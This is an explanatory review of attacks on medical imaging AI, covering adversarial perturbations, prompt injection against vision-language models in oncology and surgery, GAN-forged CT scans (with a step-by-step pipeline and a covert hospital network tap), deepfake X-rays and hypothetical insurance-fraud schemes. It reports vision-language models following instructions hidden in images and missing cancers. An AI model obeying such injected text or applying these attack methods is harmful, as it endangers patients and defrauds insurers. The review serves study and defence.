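Attacks may transfer even less well between systems whose designs differ more than those of two standard neural networks. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023), describes an early test by Shah and colleagues in which images built against one neural network reduced another network's accuracy by 45%, but reduced the accuracy of a system that looks for specific lesions in the retina by only 0.6%. The lesion-based system may be inherently more robust, or it may just have little in common with the network used to build the images. An attack built directly against it would show which explanation is right.

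Bortsova and colleagues advise companies to keep their network designs and training data private, and to avoid standard parts when this wouldn't reduce accuracy much. They think companies should still publish their evaluation methods and test data so that others can check that a system is safe. They present secrecy as an addition to other defences, and it would not protect against an employee who has the model.

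### One perturbation for many images, and one pixel

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, looked for a single perturbation that would work on most images. Finlayson's patch also did this, but it was plainly visible, while Hirano's perturbations were almost imperceptible.

Their method starts with a blank perturbation. It picks a training image at random, computes a small change that pushes the model towards an error on that image, and adds the change to the running total while keeping the total small. After several passes through the training images, the resulting perturbation causes errors on images not used to build it. Against Inception-v3, one perturbation changed the model's answer on 92% of skin images, 70% of retinal scans and 82% of chest X-rays. Random noise of the same size changed the answer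 on 14%, 1% and 2%.

All seven network designs in the study were vulnerable. Two of them gave nearly every attacked X-ray the same answer. Half of the test images were healthy, so this changed only about half of the answers. A version of the attack that aimed for a particular diagnosis also succeeded more than 80% of the time.

A universal perturbation suits an attacker who has to work quickly, because someone else can prepare it in advance and the attacker only has to add it to each file. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, built universal perturbations from ordinary photographs rather than medical images and found that they worked on medical models with ImageNet pretraining. This weakens the case for keeping training data private as a defence, at least for pretrained models. The attacks still relied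 on a model as well as the photographs.

At the other extreme, Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, changed one or a few pixels by any amount. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels allows about 842 billion one-pixel changes, far too many to try, so the researchers used an evolutionary search. It starts with 100 random changes, combines them into new ones and keeps the more effective ones. They report that the attacks succeeded on most of the medical images.

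The search needs the model's confidence scores but not its weights, so it counts as a black-box attack. It runs for up to 100 rounds of 100 candidates, so one image can take around 10,000 queries. That might be practical for somebody with a copy of the software, but a clinic that gets one yes or no per insurance claim couldn't do it.

### Vision transformers

Nearly all the models described so far were convolutional networks, which process an image by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Vision transformers, which became popular after 2020, cut the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer. Some researchers hoped this would make them more resistant to attack.

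Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared a ResNet and a vision transformer on microscope images of tumours. The main task was to tell three types of kidney cancer apart. They trained the models on images from 897 patients and tested them on images from 249 patients at a different hospital. On unaltered images, the ResNet and the transformer did equally well, with AUROCs of 0.960 and 0.958. Under the strongest of three PGD attacks, the ResNet's AUROC fell to 0.429 and the transformer's only to 0.827. On a harder task with stomach cancer, the same attack lowered the ResNet's AUROC from 0.782 to 0.

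The results support a more cautious conclusion than the researchers' view that pathology should move to transformers because of their "inherent protection". Those three attacks were extremely weak, with limits of at most 0.0015. With a limit of 0.1, PGD changed the answer on 64% of image tiles for the ResNet and 61% for the transformer, so the transformer's advantage almost disappeared. The researchers played this result down because a perturbation of 0.1 is "at the threshold for human perception". But in their observer study, people began to notice the changes at 0.19 for the ResNet and 0.13 for the transformer, so an attacker could defeat the transformer with a perturbation below both thresholds.

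### Adversarial training and its cost

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also measured what adversarial training costs on medical images. They used PGD to alter the training images. These are the AUROCs for kidney cancer:

| Model | Unaltered images | Weak attack | Medium attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
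| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Vision transformer, adversarial training | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

The ResNet lost only 0.006 AUROC on unaltered images and gained about 0.5 under the strong attack. The transformer lost more and gained less. On stomach cancer, the ResNet's AUROC on unaltered images fell from 0.782 to 0.754. Even if nobody ever attacked, the model would put about 28 more of every 1,000 pairs of patients with different cancer types in the wrong order. The strong attack still cut its AUROC to 0.595.

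Adversarial training also doesn't protect against every kind of attack. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tried AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise. Before adversarial training, it succeeded on 56% to 69% of tiles against the ResNet, depending on the settings. Afterwards it succeeded on 69% to 76%, so the training didn't help and may have made the model more vulnerable. Hirano and colleagues retrained their models on images containing ten universal perturbations, computed a new one and repeated the process five times, but the models became more robust in very few cases.

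Other defences have fared no better. In a 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues write that robustness to small perturbations, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They also argue that many researchers still test their defences too gently, without letting an attacker adapt. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues write in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) that most medical AI gets only limited security evaluation. Hospitals may therefore not know how well their own systems would withstand an attack.

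### Pathology foundation models in 2026

A foundation model is a large network that its developers train once, often on millions of images, and that others adapt to many tasks. In pathology, it turns a piece of a microscope slide into a list of features, and a small classifier turns those features into a diagnosis. Many products could share one foundation model, and Bortsova's results on pretraining suggest that this sharing would help an attacker.

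Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, tested such attacks on seven foundation models. They built a universal perturbation against one of them, UNI2-h. Their method makes the features of the altered image as different as possible from those of the original, without targeting a particular diagnosis. This leaves the classifier that relies on those features without useful information.

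On images of bowel tissue in nine categories, the perturbation reduced the accuracy of UNI2-h from 97.4% to 12.3%, about what guessing would give. It also reduced the accuracy of all six other models, none of which had been used to create it. Virchow2 fell from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.4% to 48.7%. The perturbation also worked on images from other collections and on two convolutional networks, one of which dropped from 83.1% to 20.0% on one set of images. Images of smooth muscle were less affected than those of other tissue. Smooth muscle has a fairly even texture, which fits the idea from Ma's group that rich texture makes an image easier to attack.

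Most of these foundation models are vision transformers, the type that did so well in the kidney cancer experiment. The results probably differ because of the size of the perturbation. Wang and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 20, presumably out of 255 grey levels, which is about eight times what Finlayson allowed. It is also close to the limit of 0.1 at which the kidney cancer transformer failed, if that limit is a fraction of the brightness range. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals.

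The effect was smaller when the AI had to judge a whole slide. Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about complete slides, with a perturbation designed against the model it uses to read images. SlideChat's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6% on one common breast cancer marker, but only from 54.2% to 49.1% across all tasks. The researchers say that the errors "accumulate" at slide level. However, an overall drop of only five percentage points, for an attacker with inside knowledge, suggests that much of the damage to image reading does not carry through to the assistant's answers.

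They also tried a simple defence, blurring the images slightly before analysis. This removed most of the harmful noise, but also detail that a pathologist needs. The defence stopped working once the researchers included the blurring in the attack's calculations, much as Yao's group had done with detectors.

### Instructions hidden in the picture

A vision-language model takes an image and a written request and replies in words. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads so that the model follows them. The instructions can be text inside the image.

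Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested such attacks on pictures from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas, views from inside the gut and microscope slides. They asked each model to describe the picture and, in 594 attacks, added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They put the instruction in the written request, in the picture itself or in a picture that the model saw just before, sometimes in tiny or very faint text.

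The hidden instruction raised the share of cancers missed from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. The researchers had chosen lesions that looked highly suspicious, so the models were far from ready to diagnose cancer even without an attack. Because every patient had cancer, the experiment doesn't show how easily the same trick could produce a false alarm, which is what a dishonest clinic would want.

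Faint text worked about as well as bold text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. It worked less well on the two Claude models, perhaps because they had trouble reading it. The researchers tried two defences, telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of each model check the first one's answer. The ethical instruction cut the share of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but neither defence helped the other three models.

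All of those models date from 2024. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested the same idea on somewhat newer models and on video. They showed the models 100 short clips of operations and endoscopies and asked questions such as whether there was bleeding or whether a surgical sponge was in view. The attacks supplied a false answer, either in the written request or as text on the video. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

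| Model | No attack | False text in the request | False text briefly, early in the video | False text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |

Google's newer model was much more resistant than its older one and sometimes produced a warning that the text on the video looked inconsistent, but it still got half the questions wrong when the false text stayed on screen. The companies have since released stronger models, which this study doesn't cover.

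Zhang and colleagues tested false alarms by adding text claiming that there was bleeding to ten clips without any. Qwen's accuracy fell from 70% to 3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 90% to 67%. Text disguised as ordinary device information usually lowered accuracy less than an obvious label did, but it misled o4-mini-high just as often. Asking the models to reason step by step about the colour, flow, source and amount of blood raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. With only ten clips per condition, these differences are rough estimates.

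Hidden instructions take less skill than optimised noise. A PGD attacker needs the target's weights or a good substitute, and enough programming knowledge to use them. The attackers in these two studies needed only to write a sentence and get it into the image or the request. Rando and colleagues note more broadly that automated attacks outperform people against image classifiers, while people working by hand still find the most damaging inputs for language models.

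The easier attack is less reliable. In Clusmann and colleagues' tests, the instruction raised the share of missed cancers by 35 to 67 percentage points, while white-box PGD defeated Finlayson's classifiers every time. The instruction also leaves a readable sentence in the file, which an investigator might find later. And it works only on systems that take written instructions, so an attacker still needs a mathematical method such as PGD against a classifier that just takes a retinal image and returns a number.

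## Would a doctor notice an altered scan?

A doctor would almost never notice an invisible perturbation, but would usually still make the right diagnosis because the scan looks the same. Such an attack is therefore most dangerous where software decides alone, or where the doctor trusts the software more than the image. Forged scans, by contrast, visibly add or remove a disease. In experiments, they misled most of the radiologists who didn't expect them and many of those who did.

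### The picture still looks healthy

A radiologist diagnoses a collapsed lung by looking for the lung's edge and the dark space beyond it. Perturbations as small as Finlayson's don't add or remove that edge. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) argues that an expert may therefore catch the attack easily, since the software's answer contradicts the image. *Jekyll* (Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues, 2021) also describes the attack as ineffective wherever a professional examines the image.

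This holds only if the doctor forms an independent opinion and sticks to it. IDx-DR works without a doctor, and in many other settings the doctor looks at the image with the software's answer already on the screen.

### How far readers follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. They showed radiologists the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and asked whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The radiologists had no AI results the first time, but after that they saw results that they believed came from AI programs and that a researcher had chosen. Twelve were deliberately wrong: four X-rays showing cancer were labelled "normal" and eight cancer-free X-rays were labelled "abnormal".

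Without AI, the radiologists missed those four cancers 2.7% of the time. With the wrong label, they missed them 21% to 33% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented it. Unneeded follow-ups for the other eight patients rose from 51% to 81–86%. The rise in missed cancers is more striking, because the radiologists nearly always spotted these tumours unaided, whereas the eight cancer-free X-rays must have been ambiguous to begin with. The analysis included only five radiologists, so each figure for missed cancers is based on about 20 judgements.

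The radiologists missed fewer cancers when the software drew a box around suspicious areas on the images it flagged as abnormal. They raised more false alarms when they thought the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, perhaps because disagreeing with it on the record felt legally risky.

In a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, so the gap includes both the harm from a wrong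 suggestion and the loss of help from a correct one.

Other studies found smaller or less clear effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback lowered X-ray readers' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), readers agreed with 70% of the AI's misses and 76% of its false alarms, although they would have made some of those mistakes anyway. By contrast, in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the odds of a correct final decision after a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI as when it was a person.

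None of these experiments used adversarial examples, but the doctor in an attack would face much the same situation, with a scan that looks unaltered and a wrong answer from the software. The main difference is that an attacker can cause a more obvious mistake than working software usually makes, such as a confident report of disease in a plainly healthy lung. A doctor might find that easier to overrule.

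### Adding and removing lung cancer

An attacker who expects a doctor to check the scan can change what it shows. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues did this to CT scans of the lungs. They used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One network produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones, so the first gradually learns to make convincing fakes. ("Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to an attack on a diagnostic model.)

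The team trained one GAN to add lung nodules, the small round growths that can be cancer, and another to remove them. The process is automatic:

1. The program picks a place in the lung, cuts out a small cube of the scan and rescales it to 32 points along each side.
2. It blanks out the middle of the cube, 16 points along each side.
3. The GAN fills the hole, using the surrounding tissue as a guide. The adding version learned from nodules 10 to 16 millimetres wide, and the removing version from harmless ones under 3 millimetres.
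4. The program adds some noise to hide blurring, blends the edges and pastes the cube back.
5. To remove cancer, it repeats this until no nodule wider than 3 millimetres is left. To add cancer, it can insert up to four.

The training material was a free collection of 888 scans, and each GAN took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card.

With the hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an intruder could get at the scans. One night they waited for cleaners to open the doors of a radiology department, then connected a small computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the hospital network and hid it under a floor panel. Installation took 30 seconds. They could then control the device by Wi-Fi from a waiting room about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, the images crossed the network unencrypted. Within ten minutes the device had also picked up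 the passwords of more than 27 staff. The company that supplied the hospital's archive software, which had over 2,000 installations worldwide, told them that encrypting this traffic was "not common practice".

To test whether the forgeries would fool radiologists, the researchers hired three, with two, five and seven years of experience. Each read 100 scans from the public collection, 70 of them altered. The radiologists read the first 80 without knowing that any were fake. Before the last 20, the researchers told them about the attack and asked them to find the forgeries. The table shows how often the forgeries fooled them. The counts for warned readers are calculated from the published percentages.

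| Forgery | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added, and the radiologist diagnosed cancer | 89 of 90 (99%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Cancer removed, and the radiologist found none | 81 of 90 (90%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |

Mirsky and colleagues' summary says that removing nodules fooled unwarned readers 94% of the time, but their detailed results come to 90% when each patient counts once. They also report that the attacks succeeded 70% and 90% of the time after the warning, apparently because they counted a lung cancer AI as a fourth reader. The AI, which had won a million-dollar competition, found cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and missed it in 26 of the 30 with nodules removed.

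The warning helped with added cancers but hardly at all with removed ones, probably because an added nodule gives a suspicious radiologist something to inspect, while a removed one leaves only ordinary-looking tissue. But each warned radiologist saw just five scans of each kind, so the figures are rough.

The researchers also tried a cruder method, pasting pictures of real nodules into ten scans. One of the radiologists identified all ten as fake, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted nodules cut across airways, and their grain didn't match the rest of the scan. The GAN avoided these flaws by taking the surrounding anatomy into account.

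### Altered mammograms and an attempt at training

Zhou and colleagues used GANs to make healthy mammograms look cancerous and cancerous ones look healthy. They tested the altered images on an AI model they had trained themselves. Of the 363 images the model had originally classified correctly, the altered versions changed its answer on 251, or 69.1%. Removing cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and adding it worked on 209 of 319. The model was mediocre even on the unaltered images, where it found only 44 of the 74 real cancers.

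Five breast imaging specialists then judged whether each mammogram in a mixture of real and altered ones was real. They didn't have to make a diagnosis, so the study doesn't show how often the fakes would have led to wrong treatment. Afterwards they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two, and took the test again with new images.

| Reader's experience | Fakes spotted before training | Fakes spotted after | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
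|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

After the training, two readers spotted more fakes, which Zhou and colleagues see as promising. Only the reader with 12 years of experience clearly improved in overall accuracy, from 67% to 75%. The reader with 13 years of experience also rejected more real images and went from 58% to 57%, so this reader had become more suspicious without getting better at telling real images from fakes. The readers studied only examples, with no explanation, so a proper course might do better.

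### Keeping the patient recognisable

A forger could also swap in a sick person's scan, but a doctor who compares it with the patient's earlier images might notice that the ribs or blood vessels don't match. Mangaokar and colleagues designed *Jekyll* to avoid such mismatches. It redraws a whole chest X-ray or retinal photograph to show a chosen disease, and it is trained to preserve the features that identify the patient. When it added an enlarged heart to X-rays, recognition software still matched 95% of them to the right person. Jekyll can also produce a series of images in which the disease slowly gets worse over a patient's repeated check-ups.

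Three resident physicians, none of them radiologists, each judged 150 X-rays without knowing that 50 were forged. At least two of the three saw an enlarged heart in 80% of the forgeries, compared with 88% of the real X-rays of patients who had one. When the researchers then asked them to tell real from fake, their accuracy averaged 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers had picked forgeries that had already fooled a disease classifier, so an attacker who used every image the program produced would do somewhat worse.

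Software was at first much better at spotting the fakes. A detector trained on Jekyll's output was 99.4% accurate on the heart X-rays and 98.1% accurate on the retinal photographs. The researchers then retrained Jekyll, without access to the detector, by adding a component that judged each image as a whole. After this change, the share of forged heart X-rays that the detector caught fell from 99% to 6%, though it still caught 70% of the forged retinal photographs.

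### AI-generated scans in 2025 and 2026

Mirsky's and Mangaokar's groups had to build and train their own forgery programs, but by 2026 anyone could ask a chatbot for an X-ray. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes how Tordjman and colleagues tested such images on 17 radiologists in six countries. Half of the study's 264 X-rays were real, and the rest came from ChatGPT or from RoentGen, a Stanford program that makes chest X-rays. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the images without knowing the purpose of the study. When the researchers then asked if anything seemed unusual, seven of the 17 mentioned AI-generated images. The widely reported figure of 41% is this share of radiologists, not a share of images. *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) reports that 76% of the participants hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could make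 realistic X-rays.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested newer image models from OpenAI and Google. They made some fake chest X-rays from a written description alone and others by asking a model to add a disease to a real, healthy X-ray. The second method is closer to what a fraudster would do, and its results were harder to detect. Four radiologists, who knew they were looking for fakes, caught 34% of them.

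In July 2026 Cronshaw and Williams published a survey in which 182 radiologists judged 20 AI-generated images and ten real ones. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that they were 91% accurate on X-rays and 70% accurate on CT, although the study was too small to establish that difference. The most convincing fake, a CT scan of the head, was recognised by 24% of the radiologists. An earlier study, *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* (2025), tested bone scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the skeleton.

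| Fake images | Readers | Result when looking for fakes |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays from ChatGPT | 17 radiologists | 75% accuracy |
| Chest X-rays from RoentGen | 17 radiologists | 70% accuracy |
| Chest X-rays from a description | 4 radiologists | caught 56% of fakes |
| Chest X-rays based on a real one | 4 radiologists | caught 34% of fakes |
| X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound | 182 radiologists | caught 75% of fakes |
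| Bone scans | 4 expert readers | 48–49% accuracy |

The accuracy figures count real images as well as fakes, so they aren't directly comparable with the share of fakes caught. The radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study wrongly rejected 7.6% of real X-rays. Four out of five images in that test were fake, far more than a hospital would see. If one scan in 1,000 were forged, a radiologist with the same error rate would wrongly reject about 76 real scans for every 1,000 examined. The chance of catching the forgery would be one in three if it were as convincing as the hardest fakes in the test.

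Radiologists were better at spotting fakes when they could compare them with real images. Wang and colleagues showed each radiologist a fake they had previously missed next to a real X-ray of the same disease, and said that one of the two was fake. The radiologists identified the fake about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A doctor reading a single scan usually doesn't have such a pair.

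Chatbots identified fake radiographs about as well as people did. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports that on the ChatGPT images, GPT-4o was 85.1% accurate, GPT-5 82.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 59.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.5%. GPT-4o missed some of the fakes even though it had made them. Its accuracy on RoentGen's chest X-rays was 75.5%.

### Forgeries and adversarial examples

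Public accounts often treat forged scans and adversarial examples as the same thing, and some researchers encourage this. Mirsky and colleagues call CT-GAN "an effective adversarial machine learning attack", and Zhou and colleagues call their altered mammograms "adversarial images" throughout. They are right under the broadest definition, since an attacker has supplied an input that leads a model to a wrong conclusion about the patient.

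PGD attacks and forgeries make the model fail for different reasons. A PGD attack makes the model misread the picture, so that it reports disease when the picture shows a healthy lung. When a forger adds a tumour and the model reports it, the model has correctly read a false picture. In Zhou and colleagues' study, for example, the model had an AUROC of 0.94 on the fake mammograms, judged by what they had been altered to show, compared with 0.82 on the real ones.

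The RSNA headline *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* uses "fool" in a third sense. The AI models in that study had to classify X-rays as real or fake, so being "fooled" meant misclassifying an image, not misdiagnosing a patient.

The best defence depends on whether the alteration is visible. Adversarial training wouldn't help against a forged tumour, because a visible tumour should change the model's answer. A second opinion from a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's answer would catch most errors caused by invisible perturbations, but few good forgeries. Digital signatures from the scanner would work against both. Mirsky and colleagues consider them the best way to detect their attack, but had never seen a hospital archive use them.

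## How was the attack supposed to enable insurance fraud?

A doctor would alter a patient's image so that an insurer's software confirmed a disease that wasn't there, and the insurer would pay for treatment the patient didn't need. Finlayson and colleagues described this scheme in 2018, along with versions in which a drug company or the insurer itself cheats. These attackers handle the images as part of their job, unlike the intruders who planted a device in a radiology department. The scheme was hypothetical, since Finlayson could find no insurer that used AI to check images. By 2019 the group was focusing mostly on billing codes, which insurers' software was already checking.

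### Four premises

The argument in the 2018 paper comes down to four premises:

1. Large sums depend on a diagnosis. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, or 17.8% of its economy, and the payment for a patient often depends on which diagnosis codes the provider can justify.
2. Payers will require software to confirm the diagnosis. Insurers often demand a particular test as proof before they pay, and Finlayson and colleagues expected an AI's reading of an image to become one of those tests.
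3. The sender controls the image. Whoever submits it can influence the model's answer without breaking into the model or the computers that run it.
4. The change escapes review. People can't see the perturbation, and specialists often disagree about the correct diagnosis anyway, so a second opinion may not expose a false one.

If all four premises hold, a provider can collect money for a false diagnosis at little risk. The first and third described American health care as it already existed, and the fourth had some support from the group's own experiments. The second was a forecast, and the scheme fails without it because altering an image gains nothing if no software analyzes it.

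Finlayson and colleagues also thought that medicine was badly prepared. Five companies supplied about half of the market for electronic health records and hundreds of others supplied the rest, so hospitals and insurers had no shared way to verify that a file was authentic. They added that doctors often lead the development of medical AI, though few have much training in computing.

### Where the $250 billion and $272 billion came from

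To show how common medical fraud already was, Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it may have cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. In *Science* a year later, they called it "a $250 billion industry". Both papers cite the same editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*, Jain, Nundy and Abbasi's *Corruption* (2014). The editorial gives a range of $82 billion to $272 billion, but not the $250 billion figure, and credits an article in *The Economist* headlined "The $272 billion swindle".

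Berwick and Hackbarth's *Eliminating Waste in US Health Care* (2012) gave the same range two years earlier. Berwick had previously run the federal agency in charge of Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. The paper estimated six kinds of waste and put "fraud and abuse" at $82 billion to $272 billion, with a midpoint of $177 billion. Medicare and Medicaid accounted for $30 billion to $98 billion of this. The category also includes the cost of the inspections and rules that honest providers face because of dishonest ones, so not all of the money even in the high estimate was stolen.

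Berwick and Hackbarth cite government spending tables and a 2009 FBI report. According to *Health Care Fraud*, an article about doctors as white-collar criminals, the FBI put fraud at 3% to 10% of health spending. Total spending was about $2.7 trillion, so those percentages come to $81 billion and $270 billion. The famous range therefore looks like a rule of thumb multiplied by total health spending. In *The Challenge of Health Care Fraud*, the National Health Care Anti-Fraud Association calls 3% a conservative estimate and attributes the 10% figure to some government and law enforcement agencies. The FBI's web page *Health Care Fraud*, from around 2012, gives only the low end, $80 billion a year.

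The $250 billion may be a loose rounding of the high figure. It is also close to an estimate of up to $260 billion for 2010, which *Characteristics of Physicians Excluded From US Medicare and State Public Insurance Programs* attributes to the FBI and others. The same article reports a much lower Institute of Medicine estimate of $75 billion for 2009. *Corruption in the health sector* gives a more recent estimate of $58.5 billion to $83.9 billion a year. The published estimates range from just under $60 billion to $272 billion, and both of Finlayson's papers quote figures near the top of that range.

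Even $60 billion is a strong incentive, so the choice of figure doesn't damage the argument much. A bigger problem is that most of this money has nothing to do with images. Common schemes include billing for services never performed, filing the same claim twice and giving false dates or locations. An image classifier couldn't stop these, and an altered image wouldn't help anyone commit them. The totals show that many people are willing to cheat, but they don't measure how much those people could make from adversarial examples.

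### The dermatologist, the drug company and the insurer

The first scenario in the 2018 paper is based on the real case of a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. To prevent such fraud, an insurer might require a close-up photograph of every mole and pay for removal only if a classifier reported melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist could then photograph a harmless mole, add a perturbation and submit the altered image. In the example that Finlayson and colleagues published in *Science*, a model classified a mole as benign with more than 99% confidence, then as malignant with 100% confidence after the image was altered. The dermatologist would do best to choose borderline moles, because an auditor would find it hard to argue that removing them was unjustified.

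That example assumes full access to the insurer's model, which a dermatologist wouldn't have. Noise built on a substitute model worked less well on moles than on the other images. Adversarial patches transferred better than noise. One built on a substitute model cut the mole model's accuracy to 1.37%, while a control patch made from a real medical image cut it only to 67.5%. But such a large patch would reveal the fraud to any auditor who opened the file.

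In the second scenario, a company is testing a cancer drug. Trials often measure tumour burden, the amount of cancer visible on a scan, and Finlayson and colleagues suggested that the FDA might one day require an AI to do the measuring. The company could perturb the scans so that the AI reported smaller tumours. It could even release the images publicly, since nobody would see anything wrong with them. To show the possible reward, the group cites an estimate that median revenue for a cancer drug reaches $1.67 billion within about four years of approval. In *Science* they extended the idea to readings from wearable devices, and suggested that some researchers might "adjust" a borderline result because they sincerely believed the product would save lives.

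The experiment offers less support for this scenario because the three classifiers gave yes-or-no answers and the team did not attack a model that measures tumours. The company would also need to know which patients had received the drug, because shrinking the apparent tumours of everyone in the trial would not make the treated patients look better than the comparison group.

In the third scenario, the insurer commits the fraud rather than being its target. Suppose a government guideline requires insurers to pay for vitrectomy, an operation inside the eye, whenever an AI confirms diabetic retinopathy. An insurer can't change the guideline, but it could add noise to mildly positive eye photographs so that the AI classifies them as healthy. It would then pay for fewer operations, and patients with a real disease would lose their right to one. This works only if the insurer handles the photographs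 before they reach an AI that someone else runs. An insurer that ran the AI itself could raise the threshold for a positive result instead.

The 2018 paper also describes an eye doctor who wants more positive results and sticks an adversarial patch on the camera lens. The patch would then appear in every photograph, so the doctor would not have to alter any image files. In the experiment, a patch built using a substitute model cut accuracy on eye photographs to 3.9%, compared with 78.5% for the control patch. But the researchers added their patches digitally and in sharp focus, whereas a sticker on a lens would look blurred.

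### From another patient's mole to an invisible change

A dishonest dermatologist has a much easier option than PGD, which is to send a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues expected fraudsters to start there and to move on only when insurers forced them to:

1. The insurer asks for a photograph of the mole. The dermatologist sends a picture of a real melanoma from another patient, and uses it again for the next claim.
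2. The insurer starts checking whose skin is in the picture, using human auditors or software.
3. The dermatologist goes back to photographing the right patient, and adds noise.

Since these images are almost as individual as fingerprints, the insurer could compare each new one with earlier images of the same patient. It could also search all past submissions from providers and flag an image that seems to show a person already on file under another name. These checks would make it hard to keep reusing one good melanoma image, but they would miss a perturbation because the altered photograph still shows the right patient's skin.

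This was the group's main reason for thinking that anyone would bother with noise. It explains why someone might choose noise over a swapped photograph, but not why they would choose it over a good forgery. A forgery made with *Jekyll* would usually pass the identity check too, and could also deceive a doctor. In 2018, forging a scan took far more work than running a standard attack, but chatbots have since made it easy.

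Finlayson gave a different reason in his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), which he put online the same day the *Science* article came out. He thought doctors and companies would hesitate to send an insurer an "overtly fraudulent" image, partly for technical reasons but probably more for legal and moral ones. He expected many of them to be comfortable with something subtler, such as rotating or rescaling the picture. This is plausible, but the same scruples would deter them from adding noise, since the *Science* article itself says that doing so on purpose would be overt fraud. A doctor willing to add noise anyway could send a fake image instead.

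### Tilted cameras and careful wording

The *Science* article therefore gives a lot of space to changes that aren't plainly dishonest, such as rotation. Finlayson and colleagues cite experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, who made modern image classifiers fail just by turning pictures to a carefully chosen angle. A dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle, so an investigator would struggle to prove that a particular tilt was deliberate. But rotation may not work against a well-trained medical model. Finlayson and colleagues had trained their own mole classifier on pictures rotated by up to 360 degrees, which should make it less sensitive to rotation, and they didn't report a rotation attack on it.

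Choosing the best picture is even simpler. Clinics often take several images of each patient, and Finlayson suggests in his FAQ that a doctor might send whichever one gives the best chance of approval. Suppose a photograph of a certain borderline mole has a 20% chance of getting past the insurer's classifier. If the doctor takes five genuine photographs and can test them on similar software first, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This calculation treats the photographs as independent, but five pictures of the same mole would resemble each other, so the real gain would be smaller.

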